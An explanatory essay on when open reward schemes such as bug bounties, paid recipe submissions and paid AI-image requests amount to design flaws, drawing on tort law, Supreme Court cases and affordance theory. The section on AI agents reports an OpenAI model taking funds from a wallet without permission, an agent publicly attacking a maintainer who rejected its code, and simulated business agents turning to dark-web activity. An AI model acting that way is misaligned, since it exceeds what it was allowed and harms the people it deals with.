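# When Open Incentive Structures Count as a Design Flaw in AI Deployments

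## What open incentive structures are and what a design flaw is

An open incentive structure is a reward that an operator offers to anyone who meets a stated condition, with few checks on who they are or how they meet it. The phrase is descriptive, since neither economists nor lawyers have a settled term for this. One example is a bug bounty, in which a software project pays strangers for reporting security holes. Others are the money video platforms pay uploaders per view, the tokens cryptocurrency projects give early users, and the trophies games award. Companies that run AI systems also offer such rewards. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) describes how users of Civitai, a site for sharing AI image models, post paid requests that other users compete to fill.

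Some rewards of this sort lead to abuse, meaning conduct that earns the reward, or uses the system, in a way that harms other people or defeats the reward's purpose. People disagree about whether an operator shares the blame for abuse that a careful operator would have foreseen. Part of the disagreement is about words, because "open" can describe several features of a scheme, and engineers and judges mean different things by "flaw".

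### The parts of a reward scheme

A full description of a scheme includes the reward, the condition for earning it, who may enter, how the operator checks entries, and who bears the loss when the check fails.

In a hypothetical case, a company runs a cooking app with a built-in AI assistant that drafts recipes. To expand its library, the company pays two dollars for every recipe it publishes. Each recipe must be new to the library and include ingredients, steps and a photograph. Anyone with an email address may submit recipes, under any name and as often as they like. Software compares each submission with the library, and then the company's one editor spends about ten minutes reading it.

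Who is harmed when the check fails depends on the failure. If a dull recipe gets through, the company loses two dollars and a little of its readers' patience. If the editor misses a mistake in instructions for canning green beans at home, a reader who took no part in the scheme and earned nothing from it may get botulism. Checking also takes work when it succeeds, and the people who do it may not be the people who fund the rewards. In the bug bounty for curl, a widely used open-source tool for moving data across networks, an outside fund paid the rewards while the maintainers did the checking. Stenberg, the project's founder, describes this arrangement in *The pressure* (2026) and in earlier posts.

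Openness comes in degrees, and an operator can reduce it in one respect without changing the others. The cooking company could ask for a verified name, hold each payment for a month, or accept at most three entries a week from any one person. A salaried recipe tester is at the closed end of the range, because the company picks, supervises and can dismiss that person.

### What generative AI changes

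Without an AI assistant, a contributor needs an afternoon to cook, write up and photograph one recipe. Two dollars is too little to make that worthwhile for the money alone, so most contributors are people who like to cook, and the company gets decent recipes without having arranged for it. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (Ma, 2026) describes the same mechanism in scientific publishing. Writing a plausible paper used to take expertise and time, which kept out much unreliable work before any reviewer saw it. AI has made plausible papers easier to produce, but it has not made them correspondingly easier to check.

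Ma also argues that a filter holds up only if the effort of checking one item, multiplied by the number of items, stays within the checkers' capacity. At forty recipes a week, the app's editor needs under seven hours. Once the assistant can write an entry in seconds, a few dozen people can send in four thousand a week, which would take about 667 hours to read, or some seventeen full-time editors. Entering is now worthwhile whenever the reward, multiplied by the chance of slipping through, exceeds the effort of entering, which is close to zero.

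*VEX-Bench* (2026), a test built on machine-written misinformation, compares the cost of generating false articles with the cost of fact-checking them. With the cheapest models in the study, a false article cost about a tenth of a cent to generate and more than twenty cents for an AI agent to check, a ratio above one hundred. With more expensive generators, checking cost several times as much as generating. These figures include no human labor, because software also did the checking. Falling prices may not close the gap. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an estimate that the price of a given level of language-model performance drops by a factor of 10 to 1,000 each year, but cheaper models also lower costs for the person flooding the scheme, and about two-thirds of the fact-checking cost in *VEX-Bench* went to web searches.

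Ma doubts that better AI alone will restore the balance, for two reasons. Better generation lets one person produce many more items, but a checker, however good, still has to review them one at a time. And even if the best systems become reliable, paper mills and careless authors can keep using worse ones as long as plausible results earn the reward.

This does not hold for every kind of entry. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) is about tasks where answers are harder to find than to check. An obscure fact, for example, may take a long search to find but only a moment to confirm. The paper gives software security as the opposite case, since writing code can be easy and proving it free of security holes very hard. A scheme's exposure to AI therefore depends heavily on its condition. In the cooking app, software can easily check that a recipe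 is new, but it takes much more work to check that the recipe is safe to eat, which is what matters to the reader.

Researchers in some fields disagree about how far existing checks have already failed. Online survey panels, which pay people small sums to answer questions, are a kind of open scheme. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an automated respondent that got past the surveys' quality checks, and concluded that researchers can no longer assume a coherent answer comes from a human. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) replied that this overstates the case and conflates separate risks. They disclose that one of them works for Prolific, a company that recruits survey participants, and that another used to advise it.

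### Three meanings of "design flaw"

An engineer who calls a reward scheme flawed usually means that it defeats its own purpose. A recent example is Google's bug bounty for its open-source software, which opened in August 2022 and paid between $100 and $31,337 per bug. Poireault (2026), in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*, reports that Google has suspended the program until 2027 because of a surge in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid". Google had already stopped accepting AI-generated reports to the program that spring, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*.

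A scheme can fail in this sense without any abuse, because honest and accurate reports can also overwhelm a project. The Internet Bug Bounty, the fund that had paid curl's rewards, paused its payouts in the same season. HackerOne, the platform where researchers file such reports, explained that AI-assisted research was finding flaws faster than open-source projects could fix them.

A scheme has a moral fault, as distinct from a design flaw, when its designer wrongs somebody, for instance by exposing people, for the designer's own gain, to a danger they had no say in. A scheme can have this fault whether or not it works, and working very well may make it morally worse.

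A legal defect is a feature of a design that can make the designer liable. In American law, design defects fall under product liability, the rules on harm from defective goods. Much of that field rests on strict liability, under which a seller can owe compensation without having been careless. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, scholars and lawyers, publishes influential summaries of the common law called Restatements. CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a casebook chapter for law students, explains that the Restatement on products adopted in 1998 sorts defects into errors of manufacturing, design and warning. Its test for design defects is close to a test for carelessness. Henderson and Twerski, who drafted the rule, defend it in *Arriving at Reasonable Alternative Design*. In most cases, the injured person must show that a reasonable alternative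 design was available and that without it the product was not reasonably safe. Critics object to requiring this proof when an alternative design could be one kind of evidence among others. It is also unclear whether a payment rule is a "product", since courts developed these tests for physical goods.

A scheme can be flawed in one of these three senses without being flawed in the others. Suppose thousands of bland but harmless recipes pour into the cooking app. The company has designed a bad scheme and is wasting money on it, but it has hardly wronged its readers, and none of them has grounds to sue. Now suppose the company pays contributors by the view instead of a flat fee. Contributors discover that recipes involving open flames attract views, traffic doubles, and a twelve-year-old copies one and is badly burned. Measured by traffic, the scheme is a success. Many people would still say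 that the company had wronged the child, and whether the child's parents could win in court is a separate question. A company can also be legally liable without being morally at fault. For example, a careful shop that sells a pressure canner with an invisible crack can be strictly liable if the canner injures someone.

Lawyers draw the same line. In *Intervening Wrongdoing in Tort*, Goldberg and Zipursky (2009) study when one person must compensate the victim of another person's wrong. They confine their argument to tort, the law of private claims for injury. They treat the moral duty to avoid enabling wrongdoing as a separate question and leave open whether governments should regulate the conduct instead.

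### The legal vocabulary

Most claims against the operator of a reward scheme would be for negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. IRMI's insurance glossary entry *negligence* lists the four elements the injured person must prove: a duty of care, a breach of it, proximate cause and an injury. Duty and proximate cause are the hardest to prove when a third person did the harm.

A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions to protect someone else. People ordinarily have no duty to protect one another from criminals. In *Walls v. Oxford Management* (1993), reprinted in CALI's *Duty As a Function of Foreseeability (Socratic Script)*, a man sexually assaulted Deanna Walls in her car at the New Hampshire apartment complex where she lived. Over the previous two years, the complex had seen eleven car thefts and thirty-one incidents of theft or vandalism, but nobody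 had reported an attack on a person. The state's supreme court held that landlords have no general duty to protect tenants from crime, but discussed exceptions, including one for "an especial temptation and opportunity for criminal misconduct brought about by the defendant". The court accepted that a landlord can owe a duty when responsible for a known defect, such as a broken lock, that foreseeably raises the risk of attack, but it would not create a duty merely because crime was foreseeable.

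A harm is foreseeable if a careful person in the defendant's position would have expected that general kind of harm, even if the exact sequence of events was unpredictable. If someone publishes untested canning instructions, a reader's botulism is foreseeable, but a house fire that starts because somebody used the printed recipe as kindling is not. Judges have long disagreed about how large a role foreseeability should play. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), railway guards helping a man onto a moving train knocked a package of fireworks from his arms. The fireworks exploded and knocked over scales at the other end of the platform, which hit Helen Palsgraf. Justice Cardozo, writing for the majority of New York's highest court, found no negligence toward her because the guards had no reason to think the package endangered someone standing so far away. Justice Andrews, dissenting,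 thought that everyone owes care to the world at large and that the problem was how far to trace the consequences.

An intervening act is something a third person does between the defendant's carelessness and the injury. If it relieves the defendant of liability, lawyers call it a superseding cause. Goldberg and Zipursky illustrate the older approach with a train engineer who neglects to sound the horn at a crossing. A careless driver bumps another car onto the tracks, and the train hits it. Under the "final cause" rule, the engineer was not liable because the driver's carelessness came last. The modern Restatement of negligence law drops that rule. The engineer is liable if the collision was among the risks that made it careless not to sound the horn, and a jury divides the damages between the engineer and the driver.

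California's standard jury instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 432. Affirmative Defense* (2025), also makes this defense hard to establish. To avoid liability on this ground, a defendant must prove that the third person acted later, that a reasonable person would find the act highly unusual or extraordinary, that the defendant had no reason to expect it, and that it caused a different kind of harm from what would be expected. Under an earlier Restatement, which Open Casebook's *Class 20* summarizes, even a criminal act does not cut off liability if its likelihood was the reason the defendant's conduct was negligent.

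Goldberg and Zipursky think the modern Restatement misdescribes what courts do. They argue that, read literally, it would expose a fertilizer manufacturer to claims from the victims of a terrorist who turned the product into a bomb, if the company knew of the danger and could have reduced it. A federal appeals court threw out such a suit. Goldberg and Zipursky accept that courts sometimes hold a background actor liable for another's wrong, but on narrower grounds than foreseeable risk.

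The U.S. Code's *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*, commonly called Section 230, is a 1996 federal law that bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. Exceptions include federal criminal law, intellectual property and certain sex-trafficking claims. The law was still in force in September 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Protection for Private Blocking and Screening of Offensive Material*.

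Reward schemes make it harder to decide who counts as the "somebody else". Under the statute, a content provider is anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. If a contributor writes the bad canning instructions unaided, the cooking company can plausibly point to the contributor. But if the company's own assistant drafted them and the company's two-dollar reward prompted the submission, an injured reader will argue that the company was responsible in part. The statute has no provision on AI output, so courts have to apply wording from 1996.

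### The question and four answers to it

Suppose a contributor has the assistant write fifty canning recipes, tests none of them, and collects a hundred dollars. The company knew that it was paying for volume and that its one editor could not keep up. A reader follows one of the recipes and ends up in the hospital. Does the company share responsibility, or is the contributor alone responsible?

One answer is that the contributor is responsible. Thousands of other people had the same offer and did not send in instructions they had never tried, and a two-dollar offer does not force anyone to do so.

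Some design theorists answer that the app's design encouraged the act. They study affordances, the things that an object or system makes possible, easy or inviting for a particular person, and they hold that whoever arranges these contributes to what people do.

A third answer, from the economics of security, emphasizes prevention much more than blame. The party that could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost, the "cheapest cost avoider", should pay for it, so that it has a reason to prevent the next one.

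Some lawyers think no new principle is needed, because courts already hold people responsible for the foreseeable results of situations they set up, including what others do in them.

Some of these answers are compatible. For example, someone can think the contributor is unscrupulous and still want the company to pay the hospital bill.

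## The case for holding the user responsible

People who hold the user responsible look first at the contributor who sent the cooking app fifty canning recipes without testing any of them. That contributor knew strangers would follow the instructions and could have cooked a batch before submitting. The two-dollar offer may explain why the idea came up, much as an unlocked door explains why a burglar picked one house over its neighbor, but they argue that the company no more shares the blame than the homeowner does. They trace the causes of a harm back until they reach a person who understood the act and was free not to do it, and they blame that person. They would keep tracing past a child, someone acting under a threat, or a contributor whom the company had told that its editor cooked every recipe, because these people lacked either the freedom or the knowledge.

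Holders of this view can admit that the offer led to more bad recipes, so they do not have to claim that technology is neutral. They deny only that this makes the company partly responsible for each one. They can also argue that if the offer accounts for the careless entries, it also accounts for the careful ones, so the cooks who tested their recipes would deserve no credit.

### A driver at 115 miles an hour

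An American court came close to this view in a lawsuit against General Motors. Michael Bigham was driving a 1960 Chevrolet Impala at about 115 miles an hour on an Indiana highway when he hit the back of a car going 55. The crash left Philip Schemel, a passenger in the slower car, paralyzed from the neck down for a month, and TIME reported after the ruling that his left arm and leg were still partly paralyzed. Bigham's insurer paid. Schemel then sued General Motors, arguing that a car able to go so fast served no useful purpose, that the company should have expected someone to drive it that way, and that its advertising, though truthful, encouraged irresponsible drivers.

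The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the suit by two votes to one in *Schemel v. General Motors Corporation* (1967). Judge Knoch wrote that a manufacturer must avoid hidden dangers, but that the danger of such speeds is obvious. He held that a manufacturer does not have to guard against "grossly careless misuse of his product by reckless drivers". He left safety standards for cars to legislators and saw no duty to conceal an engine's power in advertisements.

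Judge Cummings voted with Knoch but called the advertisements reprehensible. He rejected the part of the claim about them because Schemel had not alleged that Bigham ever read them. Open rewards differ because people who claim a reward have nearly always seen the offer.

Judge Kiley, dissenting, disputed the argument from choice. Kiley wrote that under Indiana law a later act does not break the chain of causation if the defendant could reasonably have foreseen it, and that General Motors knew some drivers went over 100 miles per hour. The company had defended the car's top speed as "reserve power" for passing. Kiley would have let a jury weigh that benefit against the injuries.

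The majority held that General Motors had no duty to prevent this kind of misuse, and did not answer Kiley on causation. It relied on the court's earlier decision in *Evans v. General Motors*, which critics had already attacked as too narrow and which the court overruled ten years after *Schemel*. So *Schemel* supports the conclusion of the argument from choice without adopting its reasoning, and the modern rules on intervening acts count against that reasoning. The argument can survive as a moral one, but its supporters will find better legal support in the cases on when a business that helps a wrongdoer becomes liable for the wrong.

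### Knowing about misuse and taking part in it

Any business open to the public will have some wrongdoers among its customers. Between May 2023 and March 2026, the Supreme Court decided three cases about when such a business is liable for what those customers do, and all nine justices sided with the business each time.

*Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) arose from a 2017 ISIS attack on the Reina nightclub in Istanbul. The family of Nawras Alassaf, who died there, sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a federal law that makes people liable for aiding and abetting terrorism, which means knowingly giving it substantial help. The family argued that the companies knew ISIS supporters were recruiting and raising money on their platforms and did too little to stop them. Goldman (2023), in *The Internet Survives SCOTUS Review (This Time)*, reprints much of Justice Thomas's opinion. Thomas accepted that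 the companies knew they played some role in ISIS's activities. But he reasoned that a person who watches a robbery without calling the police is not the robber's accomplice, and that if knowledge were enough, ordinary merchants could be liable for any misuse of their goods. The companies had offered ISIS the same tools as a billion other people, and their algorithms had sorted ISIS's videos the same way as everyone else's.

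Goldman, who filed a brief supporting Google in a companion case, welcomes the result but finds some of the reasoning incoherent. Platforms are not indifferent to their users, he points out, since they constantly encourage people to post. They avoided liability because they had not encouraged this attack. An operator who pays for contributions can likewise distinguish between inviting entries and inviting harmful ones.

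Two years later, in *Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*, the Court applied these ideas to guns. Mexico had sued seven American manufacturers, alleging that they supplied dealers they knew were selling to cartel traffickers. A federal statute shields gun makers from most suits over criminal misuse of their products, but not if they knowingly break gun-sale laws, which can include aiding a dealer's illegal sales. In Justice Kagan's opinion, excerpted at length in the Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025), the Court had little doubt that illegal sales took place and that the manufacturers knew it. But aiding usually requires doing something, and Mexico had mostly described failures to act. By Mexico's own account, the manufacturers sold to everyone on equivalent terms, through independent distributors who then supplied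 the dealers at fault.

Mexico had also objected to the guns' design. Kagan replied that many law-abiding people buy military-style rifles, and that guns with Spanish-language names may appeal to millions of law-abiding Hispanic Americans. She added that federal law does not require manufacturers to make serial numbers harder to remove, and that failing to do so did not make them accomplices either.

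*Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), a comment in the Harvard Law Review, argues that the line between acting and failing to act is too easy to manipulate. A driver who hits a pedestrian has acted, but a lawyer can describe the same event as a failure to brake. A company with a long sales record can present its next sale to a suspect dealer as business as usual, and so as no new act. Reward schemes are open to the same ambiguity, since one lawyer will say the cooking company paid for thousands of untested recipes and another will say it did not stop paying for them.

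In *Cox v. Sony*, which the Court decided on March 25, 2026, the business had much more specific warnings. Cox is an internet provider with millions of subscribers. Over two years it received at least 163,148 notices linking subscribers' accounts to music piracy and cut off 32 subscribers for piracy, according to Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers' Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*. In the same period it cut off hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Supreme Court Narrows Scope of Secondary Copyright Liability in Cox v. Sony* (2026). Cox said its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the identified infringement. A jury awarded Sony and other music companies $1 billion, and an appeals court upheld the finding that Cox had contributed to the piracy.

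The Supreme Court reversed. Thomas wrote that a provider is liable for a customer's infringement only if it intended people to use the service that way. A copyright owner can prove that intent only by showing that the provider induced the infringement or sold a service tailored to it, meaning one without substantial lawful uses. Cox had discouraged piracy, and internet access has many lawful uses. Thomas also noted that the notices Cox received identified connections, not people, and that a household or college dormitory may share one connection.

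Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority had needlessly ruled out other grounds for liability, including aiding and abetting. Under aiding and abetting, a person who acts knowing that harm is certain or substantially certain to follow can count as intending it. Sotomayor's example was giving a gun to someone the giver knows is going to shoot somebody. Cox had shown only indifference, but Sotomayor warned that the majority's rule would let a provider sell a connection, without liability, to a company it knows hosts nothing but pirated material.

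Lawyers quickly applied *Cox* to AI. Sterne Kessler, an intellectual property firm, expects it to limit copyright claims against AI developers who know that some customers will produce infringing material but do not encourage it. In *Justices reject billion-dollar judgment for copyright infringement by internet service provider*, Mann expects the decision to be cited in disputes over AI systems that misbehave without anyone intending it.

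All three cases concerned whether one party was liable for another's wrong, and none settled whether the business itself had been careless. In *Smith & Wesson* the gun statute kept that second question out, as The Volokh Conspiracy notes, because plaintiffs cannot get past the statute by showing negligence alone. A lawyer for the reader who got botulism could accept all three opinions and still argue that the cooking company had failed in its own duty of care. The cases do establish that a business does not become a party to its customers' wrongs merely by knowing that some customers will do wrong.

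### What liability would cost everyone else

Another argument for holding the user responsible concerns what operators would do if they had to pay for misuse. Its fullest recent statement is *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI*, by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). The firm proposes that when someone prompts an AI system to produce something unlawful, courts should presume that the user, not the developer, is liable. A victim could overcome the presumption by showing that the developer was clearly at fault, for instance because it had designed the product to commit wrongdoing.

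The firm concedes that developers are better placed than users to make changes that reduce risk, because developers control the design. But it objects that many of those changes would be too broad. In its example, an app refuses to produce illegal content by default but eventually produces it for a user who keeps trying manipulative prompts. To bring that risk close to zero, the developer might force everyone to use structured prompts, refuse whole categories of requests or make the answers more generic. The product would then be worse for everyone because a few people abused it. Startups, unlike large companies, could not survive the lawsuits that remained, and the result would be what the firm calls a "liability cartel". Developers would also be less willing to release open-source models if they feared being sued over how strangers used them.

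Andreessen Horowitz has money at stake. It says its funds run for ten to twenty years, so it wants AI to keep the public's trust, which gives it a real reason to dislike reckless products. But it also backs the kind of startups that the presumption would protect from damages. Some companies have acted on a similar view of responsibility without waiting for new rules. For example, xAI sued a user of its chatbot Grok.

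The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets and limited government, reaches a similar conclusion out of concern for free speech. Its *What K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms Means for Liability and Free Speech* responds to a case in which a jury found Meta and Google negligent over the design or operation of Instagram and YouTube. R Street fears that if plaintiffs can label almost any choice a design flaw, AI developers will block lawful but sensitive material to be safe, and smaller companies will restrict the most because they cannot afford years in court. It wants courts to consider a user's repeated and deliberate efforts to defeat a system's safeguards when they assess responsibility. It acknowledges that its approach puts more of the burden on individual users, but prefers that to having judges shape new technology.

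Both organizations predict how companies would react but offer no measurements. Both would still allow some claims against operators. R Street accepts liability where a plaintiff can identify a specific design choice, a foreseeable risk, a reasonable precaution and a causal link to the injury. Andreessen Horowitz endorses the alternative-design test from product liability.

Those concessions matter more for rewards than for tools. The cooking app's assistant is a general-purpose tool, and severely restricting it to stop bad canning recipes would hurt everyone who wants help with a soup. But the company could hold the two-dollar reward for a month, or stop paying for canning recipes, without changing the assistant. So the strongest part of the policy argument, that precautions fall on innocent users, is much weaker when the precaution is a change to the payment. It still applies in part, because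 honest contributors would wait longer for their money, and identity checks would put off some who have good reasons for using a pseudonym.

### Whether paying for an act encourages it

Defenders of the user's responsibility accept one firm limit, that an operator who sets out to bring about the wrong is liable along with the person who commits it. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer Studios Inc. v. Grokster, Ltd.* (2005), a unanimous decision about free file-sharing software that people used to copy music and films. Grokster and another distributor, StreamCast, promoted themselves as alternatives to Napster, an earlier service, after copyright owners sued it. They made their money from advertising, which became more valuable as they gained users, and there was no evidence that they had tried to filter out copyrighted files.

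The companies relied on a 1984 ruling about the Betamax video recorder, which protected sellers of copying equipment with substantial lawful uses. According to an essay from the Cato Institute, that defense failed because the protection did not cover someone who distributes a product "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright" and shows that aim by clear statements or other active steps. Knowing about infringement would still not be enough to make a distributor liable, and neither would providing ordinary services such as technical support.

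Accepting *Grokster* means narrowing the argument from choice. The people who copied films with the software were as free and well informed as any contributor to the cooking app. If the last person's free choice always cleared everyone else of blame, Grokster should have won. Anyone who thinks the case was rightly decided has to accept that two parties can both be responsible for one wrong, and that the operator's purpose can matter as much as the user's freedom. The narrower view, that a user's free choice protects an operator who was not trying to bring that choice about, is easier to defend.

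Offering money for something can count as trying to bring it about. Payment is one of the most direct forms of encouragement, and nobody would excuse a person who hired an arsonist because the arsonist was free to refuse. But what a payment encourages depends on what someone must do to earn it. Someone who posts a paid request on Civitai for a deepfake of a real woman is paying for the wrong itself. The site is in a different position, since it runs the marketplace but did not write the request. The cooking company is paying for publishable recipes and would much prefer good ones.

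A neutral condition does not always clear the party offering the incentive, though. In *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), which Kagan discussed in *Smith & Wesson*, a mail-order pharmacy sold morphine to John Tate, a small-town doctor. Tate was buying 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, while an average physician needed no more than 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. The pharmacy gave special discounts on the largest orders, used high-pressure sales methods and carried on after federal officials warned that lawbreaking doctors were using it as a source. The Court upheld its conviction. Discounts for large orders are lawful and common, but hardly any buyer could have earned these honestly, and the pharmacy had reason to know that.

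The file-hosting site Megaupload, which paid uploaders whose files drew many downloads, is closer to a modern open reward. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that this arguably gave people an incentive to upload copyrighted files and spread the links, and that one user allegedly received more than $55,000. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the indictment charged the defendants with conspiring to launder money partly by paying users through the reward program. It also alleged that when a copyright owner complained, the defendants disabled one link to the file and left the others working. That alleged deception is much stronger evidence of purpose than the reward.

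The Supreme Court also considered payments to wrongdoers in *Taamneh*, where the plaintiffs alleged that Google had shared advertising revenue with accounts linked to ISIS. The complaint failed on this point because it did not state the amounts or the number of accounts, so Google could have approved just one video and paid $50. Justice Thomas's opinion did not rule out that such payments could amount to aiding.

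*Cox* also differs from a reward scheme in who pays whom. Subscribers paid Cox, and the music companies complained that Cox kept accepting their money. Under a reward scheme, the operator pays the abuser, and each payment is an act, even if it is automatic. The operator also can't easily argue, as the gun makers did, that it is too far removed from the abuse, because it deals with each claimant directly. In the *Smith & Wesson* litigation, the appeals court that first let Mexico's suit proceed imagined a manufacturer passing guns down a line to ten customers, eight of them known cartel agents, then adjusting its advertisements to suit the cartel and filling the order again. Just Security's *SCOTUS Rules for Gun Manufacturers in Mexico Suit But Denies Blanket Immunity*, whose author signed a brief supporting Mexico, recounts the example. The Supreme Court did not think Mexico had described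 anything so direct. An operator who knows that eight of its last ten payouts went to abusers, and pays the next ten on the same terms, is much closer to the appeals court's example.

Even then, the majority in *Cox* would require more than knowledge, such as promotion aimed at the abusers or a reward that only abuse could realistically earn. Under Sotomayor's approach, the operator could be liable once harm was substantially certain. A general reward with a neutral condition, paid mostly to honest people, is not inducement under either approach, and those who hold the user responsible have the stronger argument here.

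### When the participant is an AI agent

The argument from choice works only if somebody made the choice. Suppose the owner of an AI agent, a program that can browse, write and submit things by itself, tells it to earn money and leaves it unsupervised. The agent finds the cooking app, writes fifty canning recipes and collects a hundred dollars. The owner never thought about canning, and a court cannot fine the agent. Owners already have agents pursue paid bounties with instructions not much longer than "earn money".

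Incidents from 2026 resemble this case, though the best documented ones differ from it in some way. TechNadu's *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection* describes an agent called Kai Gritun, which opened a GitHub account on February 1 and within two weeks had submitted 103 code changes to 95 software projects. Several projects accepted its work, and it emailed maintainers to ask for paid jobs. Although it was seeking money, the main burden on others was reviewing its code. Another agent turned hostile with no payment involved. Willison (2026) reports that after Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the charting library matplotlib, rejected its code, the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice.

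The clearest example of an agent taking what it needed involves an OpenAI research model. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that on June 26 someone asked the model to update a cryptocurrency trading app, a job that required testing it. The tests needed tokens to pay network fees, and when the model could not get free ones, it used a funded wallet without permission. The tokens had little real-world value, and the model was completing a task rather than seeking a reward, but nobody had asked it to use someone else's wallet.

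Experiments suggest that a general instruction to make money can have similar results. In *Claude Coke*, Hollbeck, Peters, von Recum and colleagues (2026) put agents in charge of simulated businesses, many of which went bankrupt. The pressure to recover losses could change which tools the agents chose, and the available ways to recover were often harmful, such as dark-web activity. Because this was a simulation, it does not show how often agents would do the same in ordinary use.

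Stan (2026), in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, finds that the law doesn't clearly settle who is responsible for such conduct. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, has refused to treat AI agents as independent actors, and Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, expects responsibility to fall on the people who wrote the agent's instructions and granted its powers. Both positions rule out the least attractive answer, that nobody is responsible because the agent acted on its own.

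Andreessen Horowitz's presumption does not fit easily here either, because it makes users liable for what they prompt, and this owner's prompt was lawful. The owner told the agent to "earn money", but the more specific half of the goal, "two dollars for each new recipe with ingredients, steps and a photograph", came from the cooking company's published offer. For an agent looking for work, a posted reward works much like an instruction.

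The owner still seems responsible for running the agent without limits and keeping the proceeds, but the charge is carelessness, not knowing wrongdoing. The same complaint applies to the company, since both gave an open-ended incentive to something that would foreseeably pursue it in harmful ways. Anyone who blames only the owner therefore has to find some difference between them. One is that the owner knew the agent existed and could have restricted it or switched it off, while the company saw only an email address and a stack of recipes. That is a good reason in many cases, but it depends on who was better able to prevent the harm, not on the owner's free choice to do wrong.

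## The case from affordance theory

The argument from choice treats the cooking company's offer as the background to a contributor's decision, and design theorists study that background. The American psychologist James Gibson coined their central term, the noun "affordance", to describe how animals perceive their surroundings.

### From Gibson to a graded scale

Gibson, who gave his fullest account in a 1979 book on visual perception, used "affordance" to mean whatever a place or thing offers an animal, good or bad. A flat, rigid surface at knee height affords sitting. An adult's knee height is a toddler's chest height, so a ledge that an adult can sit on may be something a toddler leans on. In Gibson's account, affordances don't require a designer. A cliff affords falling even though nobody is at fault for it.

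Designers took up the word after Donald Norman's *The Design of Everyday Things* (1988). Norman cared about whether people can tell what they can do with an object. A door that opens with a push can still have a handle that suggests pulling, and then people pull. Norman thought designers should fix such mistakes, so the concept now involved the designer's choices. The sociologist Jenny Davis later set out to update the concept in *How Artifacts Afford*.

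Davis and Chouinard (2016), in *Theorizing Affordances*, objected that researchers mostly asked whether an object affords an act and took too little account of differences between users. They replaced this yes-or-no question with a scale and added three conditions that vary from person to person.

The scale has six "mechanisms", sorted by who makes the first move. Two of them, requests and demands, cover designs that push someone who had no particular plan. A request steers the person toward one option and leaves the others open. A speed bump is a request, since a driver can take it at full speed and put up with the jolt. A demand leaves only one option that seems possible. Facebook's sign-up form made a demand, because a newcomer could not complete it without choosing a gender.

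Three more mechanisms apply when a person already wants to do something. A design encourages the act if it makes that act more welcoming than the alternatives, discourages it if the act takes deliberate effort, and refuses it if the act seems impossible, as when a car will not lock while the engine is running and the key is in the ignition. The remaining mechanism, allowing, leaves the act available without favoring or hindering it. These mechanisms are points on a continuum, and a request becomes a demand as it gets stronger. In an earlier version, published in 2015 on the sociology site The Society Pages, Davis had only four points and compared a rope around a perimeter with a privacy fence.

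The verbs are figures of speech. The town, not the speed bump, wants drivers to slow down. Davis and Chouinard likewise trace refusals to their designers, and point out that the right user can often get around a refusal. A car that will not start without its key "refuses" most people but only discourages a thief who can rewire the ignition.

Where a design falls on the scale therefore depends on the person. Davis and Chouinard describe three conditions, and a person needs all three. Perception is whether the person knows that the act is possible. Gmail let people recall a sent message, but the option was several clicks deep in the settings, and neither Davis nor Chouinard knew about it, so they could not use it. Dexterity is whether the person has the physical and mental skill. A staircase lets most people go upstairs but refuses someone in a wheelchair. Cultural and institutional legitimacy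 is whether other people and institutions support the person in doing the thing, as they support a licensed driver but not an unlicensed one. *Characterizing and modeling harms from interactions with design patterns in AI interfaces* (2024), which applies the framework to AI systems, also stresses circumstances, such as whether the person is working under pressure.

### A board that pays for AI images

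Suppose a company runs a message board where one member describes a picture, others make it with AI, and the requester thanks whoever did it best. The rules ban sexual images of real people who have not agreed to them, but the company does nothing to enforce the ban. At this stage the board allows a member to make such an image of a local newsreader. A member who wants to do it can, and nothing on the page sets it apart from drawing a dragon.

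The company then lets requesters offer money. If a requester offers fifty dollars, the company holds it, keeps a tenth and pays the rest to the winner. For a member who was already willing to make the banned image, it is now worth more than an unpaid dragon, so the board encourages it. For a member who had never thought of making one, the offer is a push from outside, which makes it a request. The requester is partly responsible, because they could have offered the money for a dragon instead. But the company chose to build a payment system that works just as well for images its own rules ban.

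Next, because many requests are too vague to fill, the company replaces the blank box with a form that has fields for the person in the picture, reference photographs, clothing and style. Its designers may have had portraits of game characters in mind, but a form with fields for a name and a face suits a fake of a real woman much better than it suits a landscape. A requester who might have typed "a knight" into the blank box now sees a field for somebody's name, and the maker no longer has to hunt for photographs.

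The company begins to choose what people see when it ranks requests by the size of the reward. If requests for banned images offer the largest rewards, people who came for pictures of dragons see them first. Encouragement applies to people who already want to do something, whereas a ranked page also shows the offer to members who were not looking for it. Of the four features, ranking does the most to move the site from encouraging an action to requesting it. It is also the hardest to attribute to anyone but the company, because requesters set the prices but do not decide the order of the page.

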